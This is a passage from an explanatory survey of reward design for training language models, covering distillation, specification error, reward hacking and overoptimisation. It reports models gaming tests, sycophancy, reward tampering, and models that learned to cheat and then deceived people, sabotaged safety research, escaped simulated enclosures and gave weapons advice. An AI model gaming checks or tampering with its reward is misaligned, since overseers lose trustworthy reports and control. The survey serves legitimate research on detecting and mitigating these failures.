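As Wang and colleagues point out, checking only the answer gives a guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. This is the best argument for examining the reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewards for the answer alone teach models to guess an answer and then verify it, because this always earns at least as much as giving up. It suggests penalising bad methods during training but does not test the idea.

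### Scores from a teacher

*On-policy distillation*, the method in the experiment with 10 and 70 updates, scores individual tokens without a separate reward model. A smaller "student" model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the reward is about −3. If the teacher gives it 0.66, the reward is about +0.1.

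Thinking Machines Lab illustrates token-by-token scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher model's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of thought. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed naturally from the text before it. GRPO would have given every token the same negative score.

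The Qwen team's figures, as Thinking Machines Lab reports them, suggest that on-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU (graphics processor) hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours, but it relied on a teacher model that had already been trained.

A higher-scoring teacher isn't always useful. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher must have a way of thinking compatible with the student's and abilities the student did not encounter in training. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post summarising another paper, reports that the token scores become unreliable over long answers.

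### Scores from feedback

The best available model has no stronger teacher, so Hübotter and colleagues use the model as its own teacher after showing it what went wrong.

Suppose a model writes a program that crashes with a division-by-zero error on line 73. A pass/fail reward records only the failure. The SDPO method gives the model the error message and has it recalculate the probability of every token in its original program. Each token gets a negative number if it became less probable and a positive one if it became more probable. In one example, a model had to list "all numbers from 1 to n", included n, and received the feedback "Don't include n." Given this feedback, only the few tokens responsible for the mistake became less probable.

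On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

SDPO can also work with only pass-or-fail results, by using a successful answer from the same group as feedback on the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that lead comes from one of the ten comparisons, in chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. SDPO's lead averages about one point across the other nine, and GRPO scored higher in three of them.

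Written feedback helps most clearly on problems the model has never solved, because an error message is informative even when every attempt fails. On very hard programming questions, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. But SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand its own mistakes, and Hübotter and colleagues found that it can do worse than GRPO with weaker models.

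### What a wrong step score costs

All these learned scores can be wrong, and scoring more steps creates more opportunities for error. If a scorer scores each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error in 64% of 50-step solutions.

The damage depends on how much the learner trusts the scores. Suppose a solution has an 80% chance of success, and the next step is a mistake that lowers it to 20%. The scorer correctly estimates 80% before the step but wrongly estimates 90% after it.

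| How the learner credits the step | After a success | After a failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the scorer's estimate | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Final outcome minus the estimate before the step | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

A learner that uses the change in the scorer's estimate will repeat the mistake. A learner that waits for the outcome gets the right average because it doesn't use the wrong estimate. It uses the earlier estimate only as a baseline, so an error there would just add noise. But a single attempt can mislead this learner, since a success follows the bad step one time in five. Finer credit reduces that noise only to the extent that the learner relies on the scorer.

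On-policy distillation relies heavily on its scorer, the teacher model. Thinking Machines Lab gives each token credit only for its own score, not for what follows. It calls the reward "unhackable", in the sense that a student can do well only by behaving in ways to which the teacher assigns high probability. But if the teacher assigns high probability to a mistake, the student will learn it. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for language models, describes a training program that can use the teacher's scores alone or add them to a task reward. Adding a verified outcome gives the student at least some evidence when the teacher is wrong.

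## Specification error: when the reward rates the wrong thing

A verified outcome corrects a learner only if the check measures what the designer wanted. *Specification error* is any difference between what the reward function rewards and what its designer wanted. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting such a difference.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep a floor clean and rewards it for every scrap of dirt it picks up. The robot can get more reward by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again than by leaving the floor clean. In this case the designer could have written a better rule. But there are some goals that no reward function can express, and a reward function fitted to people's judgements can pick up the wrong pattern.

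### What the reward hypothesis requires

According to the reward hypothesis, a goal can be expressed as an expected sum of scalar rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

Here, a goal is a set of preferences between outcomes. An outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, or a lottery over several histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, it always leads to the preferred lottery. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the goal does. Under these definitions, a reward function can capture a goal only if the goal meets five conditions.

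| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | One that can't weigh justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | One that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | If A beats B, a coin toss between A and C beats a coin toss between B and C | A limit on average emissions |
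| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | One that accepts no added risk of death for any gain in speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it | "Turn left exactly once" |

The first four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that we can give every complete history a number u, so that the better lottery always has the higher average u. This already provides a reward of sorts, because the reward at each step could be the change in u. But calculating it might require remembering everything that had happened so far.

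The fifth condition removes the need for memory. It allows a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is everything after it, and the discount γ(t) may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the goal meets all five conditions. The hypothesis therefore holds for only some goals.

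### A task no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a task that no Markov reward captures. An agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

A smaller case shows why. An agent walks through two rooms and must turn left in exactly one of them. Let the rewards for turning left and right be a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c. The two unacceptable ones earn a + c (left twice) and b + d (right twice). Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. In terms of the fifth condition, the earlier step reverses the preference,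 because right is the better second turn after a left, and left is better after a right.

The designer can fix this by including the agent's first turn in the state and rewarding the opposite turn in the second room. The same fix works for some goals that involve risk. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the coin's result always gives a total of exactly 1. A designer who subtracts four times the variance from the average will prefer the steady total, which scores 1 rather than 0.5, but the agent can aim for it only if the state records the coin's result.

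Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a matching reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both. A designer can therefore introduce an error by reusing a reward unchanged in a new environment.

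### Limits on averages

A richer state doesn't help with goals that break independence. Suppose a delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible, with average emissions of no more than 10 units a day. A slow van makes 5 deliveries a day and emits 8 units, while a fast van makes 9 and emits 12, so the company prefers the slow van. Now suppose the van stays in the garage on half the days, chosen at random. The slow van then averages 2.5 deliveries and 4 units a day, and the fast van averages 4.5 deliveries and 6 units. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers the fast van. A reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of emissions can't reproduce this switch, because halving both vans' average rewards doesn't change which is larger.

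In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver and colleagues proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that many tasks involve conflicting objectives, and argued for giving agents a separate reward for each.

The two papers partly address different questions, since an agent could become intelligent by maximising one number even if that number didn't capture everything its designer wanted. Vamplew and colleagues have a point on the narrower question of what rewards can express. Bowling and colleagues accept that a list of rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, but those goals break at least one of their conditions. Whether that matters depends on whether we regard those goals as irrational. A limit on average emissions is hard to dismiss as irrational,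 because it is an ordinary thing for a company to want.

The restriction applies to both fixed and learned rewards, because either way the agent maximises an average of single numbers. A test suite or reward model avoids the two-room problem if it scores the answer as a whole. But neither can make a mix of answers score higher on average than the best single answer. Suppose a designer wants a language model to answer "red" half the time and "green" half the time. If the two scores differ, the best policy is to give the higher-scoring colour every time, as in the rainbow question, and if they are equal, an even mixture is no better than always saying "red".

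### The boat that didn't finish the race

Many specification errors are simpler and come from a designer choosing a convenient measure, called a *proxy*, in place of the real goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the points would reflect progress in the race.

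The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. The learning algorithm worked correctly and found a very good policy for the reward it had.

Google DeepMind (2020) classifies the boat's points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, like the reward that taught a simulated cyclist to ride in loops. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, the boat would have earned nothing for a full circle. But designers rarely derive intermediate rewards this carefully. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts use them because the true measure of success is often too sparse to learn from, and choose them by ad hoc trial and error.

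### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and J₂ its expected return under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms.

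| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? | What the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone |

In the first row, forgetting the kitchen does no harm, but only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. One policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans anything else, so it earns 0.6 under both rewards. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always, so it earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The first policy earns more under the proxy, even though it is much worse under the true reward.

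Skalse and colleagues prove that, if every probabilistic policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Expected return changes smoothly with a policy's probabilities, so a proxy that gets the value of the kitchen relative to the attic even slightly wrong will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

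If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem with a correction that excludes lists where every policy behaves like a mixture of the same two policies.

Nearly every reward in use is hackable by this definition, because it requires only that a harmful change exists, not that training is likely to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives one closer to ordinary usage. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If typical human play is the base policy, the CoastRunners agent easily meets this definition, because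 most people finish the race.

### Stronger agents can do worse

A faulty reward can do more harm when the agent is more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulations, which covered traffic, epidemic policy, insulin doses and an Atari shooting game. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got larger.

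| What was wrong with the proxy | Proxies tested | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| It measured the right things but weighted them wrongly | 4 | 1 |
| It measured something different from the real goal | 4 | 3 |
| It measured only part of the area that mattered | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. It was rewarded for a high average speed across all cars, as a proxy for the real goal of a short average journey time. Suppose 20 cars are travelling on the motorway at 20 metres per second. If the agent's car joins, all 21 cars travel at 18, but if it stops on the slip road forever, the average is 400/21, or about 19. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck on the slip road.

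The change from merging to stopping was abrupt, and Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes like this with four of the nine proxies. A designer who tested only small agents would have had little warning. Longer training, finer control over the car and better information about infections also lowered the true reward in the cases they tried.

Greater ability doesn't always make matters worse. In the shooting game, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without firing. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, which also raised their true score. The researchers deliberately wrote faulty proxies, so the five-out-of-nine result isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

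### Reward hacking in language models that write code

When developers use verifiable rewards to train language models to program, the tests may be incomplete or the task impossible as written. A model can then earn the reward by passing the tests without doing the task.

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research in separate tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced these other behaviors.

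Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found cheating possible. They then placed it in simulated security incidents, with another language model inventing the results of its actions. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated computer systems. It also gave advice on biological weapons when a grader appeared to want it. The same model before this training and the public Claude models all misbehaved less.

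The damage seems to have been less general than in the 2025 study. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude model on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

This fits a pattern that OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms a representation of what its grader rewards and uses it to choose actions. The CoastRunners agent didn't need such a representation because it only repeated movements that had led to points. A reward-seeking model can look for the grader in new situations, which makes its behaviour harder to predict from the original flaw in the reward.

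The 80 environments were chosen for being hackable, so the experiment shows the effect of concentrated exposure to flawed tasks, not the effect of mixing a few of them with thousands of sound ones. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its ordinary training contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not identify a single cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models and hypothesised that better training environments were responsible. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

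IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained in deliberately flawed environments. Exploitation emerged in nearly all of them, sometimes because a model stumbled on a flaw and training then reinforced exploiting it.

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a comparison of finished models by the security company Gray Swan, in which the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap this wide suggests that training on verifiable rewards doesn't inevitably cause reward hacking, though one set of test scenarios isn't enough to show which developer has the best training.

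### Tampering with the reward itself

The boat circled in the lagoon because the game's rules awarded points for it. If it had instead rewritten the score in the computer's memory, that would have been *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward.

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and note that the boundary is somewhat blurred. If the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function can penalise it like any other bad behaviour.

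A faulty scoring rule and a tampered reward still need different repairs. Awarding points for progress around the course would have stopped the boat from circling. But no improvement to the scoring rule would help if the agent could overwrite the result, because the learner would receive whatever number the agent wrote. The standard formalism assumes that the agent can't control the machinery that computes the reward. A software agent may run on the same computer as the program that grades it, however, so engineers have to isolate the two to make this assumption true. Addiction and self-stimulation experiments show that animals are vulnerable to something similar.

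To test whether mild cheating could lead to tampering, Anthropic trained language models in a series of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheating, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models sometimes changed this code, though in well under 1% of trials. The model trained on 80 hackable environments was also willing to tamper with its reward function. In both studies, the models learned to cheat within the rules of flawed tasks before they interfered with the reward itself.

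### When the reward is learned wrongly

A learned reward model can fail even when a suitable reward exists and nobody has written a bad rule. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the error by splitting the learned reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q measures whether an answer is acceptable, s is an irrelevant feature that the judges' choices happened to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the reward comes from q.

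For example, let s be flattery and α be 0.4. Before training, the policy gives three types of answer.

| Type of answer | Share before training | q | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong and flattering | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and plain | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these answers, the reward model gives its highest reward to wrong, flattering ones, even though right answers score 0.4 and wrong answers average only 0.1. A policy that maximised the reward would give only wrong, flattering answers, and its accuracy would fall from 70% to zero. Lighter training on the same reward could still help by making plain wrong answers less common.

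The judges can also be mistaken. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead earned reward from the learned model by placing its hand between the object and the camera. A second camera would have exposed the mistake, but more judgements from people watching the same camera would have repeated it.

OpenAI's article on CoastRunners proposed human feedback as one remedy, but it also gave an early warning that a neural network that learns a reward can have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. The network can reward a string of nonsense symbols because nothing in its training data taught it otherwise, a mistake that a person writing a rule by hand is unlikely to make.

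### Finding and repairing the error

| | Fixed reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Omits or mismeasures something the designer wanted | Rewards an irrelevant feature, or copies the judges' mistakes |
| How engineers find it | Read the rule and watch what trained agents do | Ask people to judge the policy's latest answers and compare their verdicts with the scores |
| How they repair it | Change the rule | Collect new judgements and retrain the model |
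| What the repair can break | The new rule may have another loophole | Scores for unrelated answers may change |

A fixed reward is usually easier to repair than a learned one. Anyone who watches the boat circle can see which points it is collecting, change how the game awards them and check the result. In a learned reward, the error is spread over many parameters. After correcting the model on a hundred flattering answers, people still can't be sure that it won't reward flattery in a different style.

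Errors in fixed rewards are harder to find when there are very many rewards to check. Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and in April 2026 it stopped all changes to them for about a month. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

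Some errors became visible only in the model's behaviour. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after it began addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats to its answers. The researchers returned to an earlier copy of the model, which removed the habits, and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn them again. Correcting the reward alone wouldn't have been enough, because the policy had already learned the habits.

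Designers can also combine the two types of reward by writing a rule and then correcting it with human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a reward repaired this way earns at least as much true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

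## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised too far

A reward model learns from answers that people have already compared, but training the policy changes the answers it produces. Suppose the longer answer won most comparisons because the shorter one usually left something out. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which works well for answers of 50 to 200 words. The policy then learns to write 500 words, then 1,000, and its score keeps rising long after the extra words stop being useful.

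In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe how training pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The reward model's mistakes also don't cancel out, because the policy avoids unusual answers that the reward model underrates and produces more of those it overrates. When this continues until the answers get worse while the score still rises, the result is called *overoptimisation*.

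### An artificial judge

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing how good the answers are at every stage, which would take a huge number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which defined what counted as a good answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

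The proxy score was optimised either by best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, or by reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases, the KL divergence from the starting policy was measured. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy has a gold score of 0, these curves fit the results:

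Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the step size and penalty that shared those letters earlier. α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

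### Where the curves peak

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 0.8, where d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4 nats. Choosing the best of about 150 answers reaches this peak. Choosing the best of 22,000 takes more than a hundred times as much computing, but it raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.6.

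For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, where the KL divergence is 20 nats. The score falls to 0.67 at 64 nats, and at 148 nats the policy is no better than it was at the start.

Larger proxy reward models reduced overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size of reward model, while β fell as the models grew. In the example, cutting β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from 20 to 35 nats and raises the peak gold score from 0.90 to 1.07. They tested only two policy sizes, but the larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner, as the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

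KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. The two looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

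### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for positive noise, but the average gold score still rises by 1/1.25 = 0.8 points for each extra point of proxy score.

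The fall therefore requires errors, such as the rule about length, that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such errors, and mention that in other experiments their policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Experiments with a gold model can show how a policy exploits the gap between a proxy and whatever labelled its data. The gold model's labels are cheap and perfectly consistent, so the researchers could measure small effects thousands of times. But the gold model is right by definition, so the experiment leaves out the gap between what judges choose and what people want. If judges prefer flattering answers, a proxy can match their preferences perfectly and still train a policy to flatter. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models may also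 make similar mistakes to one another, in which case a proxy might agree with a gold model more than it would with people.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they had no simple formula for this relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were hardly better than chance.

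Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a simple model to derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain. In the model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of N draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so a policy trained on these comparisons can't gain more than about σ√(2 log M), ignoring a constant that depends on how many of the answers suit a given prompt. Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), so the smaller of K and log M sets the limit.

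The amount of optimisation should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M raises log M by 0.69, so it justifies only about 0.69 more nats of optimisation.

Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Across that range √(log M) grows by only 40%. When the labels had no noise, a straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fit almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the broader finding that returns diminish sharply. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one.

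### A small average error can cause a large loss

Engineers usually check a reward model's accuracy on answers from the starting policy. Suppose one in 1,000 of these answers is a certain kind of nonsense worth 0, which the reward model scores at 2, and that it correctly scores all other answers, the best of which are worth 1. Its average error is only 0.002, but the policy that maximises its score writes only nonsense. The *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible policy, is 1, the largest it can be. This policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, well within the range of the experiments above.

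*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. Regret is guaranteed to be low if the reward model's error is close enough to zero, but for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem.

In a related result cited by Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed that a policy trained on the plain reward estimate can fail even in a simple setting where the estimate converges to the truth as comparisons accumulate. Training on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of answers poorly covered by the data, succeeds as long as the data cover the kinds of answer a good policy would give.

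### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether this works depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. X is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, for example as 1/x².

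Suppose we change a policy only by raising to 10/t the probability that it produces an answer whose reward is too high by more than t. Each such answer earns at least t extra reward, so the average reward rises by at least 10.

| Threshold t | How often the policy produces such answers | KL divergence if the tail is 1/x² | KL divergence if the tail is e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
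| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the 10 points with almost no KL divergence by giving rarer and more extremely overrated answers. Its answers are otherwise unchanged, so their true value does not improve. With the exponential tail, the divergence needed stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty far enough makes the policy's true value arbitrarily high.

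Tests of two open reward models mostly found no heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search also found token sequences that one reward model overrated, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence from the original language model by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

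The guarantee for light tails covers one kind of failure, and it may not apply to reward models, because their errors probably depend on the true value. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold scores fell with no sign that extreme outliers were needed. Designers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by giving the reward an upper and lower limit, like the proof scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But limits alone wouldn't have stopped the nonsense in the earlier example, which never scored above 2.

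### KL penalties and ensembles in practice

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on the same tasks. Some of its results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing programming tests by hard-coding the outputs or altering the checks.

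| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Gaming (%) | Programs that work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on attacks | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

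The penalty removed 41% of the increase in sycophancy but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness. In programming, it removed 25% of the gaming and 42% of the gain in working programs. Stopping training early would probably have had roughly the same effect.

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained separately, in the hope that they make different mistakes. If three models score an answer 2, 2 and −1, the average is 1 and the minimum is −1, so a policy trained on the minimum will avoid that answer. Taking the minimum is a form of the pessimism that worked in Zhu and colleagues' analysis. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking when a gold model supplied the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies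 still exploited any mistake that all the members shared. Models trained on the same comparisons will often share mistakes, and if all three overrate a flattering answer, taking the minimum doesn't correct the error.

### Retraining on fresh answers

Engineers can also collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did with their robots. Gao and colleagues' curve gives a prediction for this. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the constants stay the same. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

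R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from retraining over k rounds is βd log k. With β = 0.2 and d = 4.5, two rounds add 0.62 to the gold score, a third adds another 0.36, and a fourth adds another 0.26.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each new reward model was harder to exploit than the last, but for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method tested.

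Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far did much better than the alternatives. The worst combination kept the dataset at a fixed size by sampling from each round and continued training from the previous round's policy. A policy that learns bad behaviour in one round may keep it in the next. Restarting every round from the original policy was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

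Engineers sometimes edit a reward model to correct a known fault, such as rewarding bullet points, and then need to check whether the edit worked. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted the effect without any training. They scored a sample of the policy's answers with the old and new reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, they then measured how strongly each feature, such as the number of headers, was associated with the change in score. In 54 runs with a small model, the forecast was consistent in 20 cases, and in all 20 it correctly predicted whether the feature would become more or less common.

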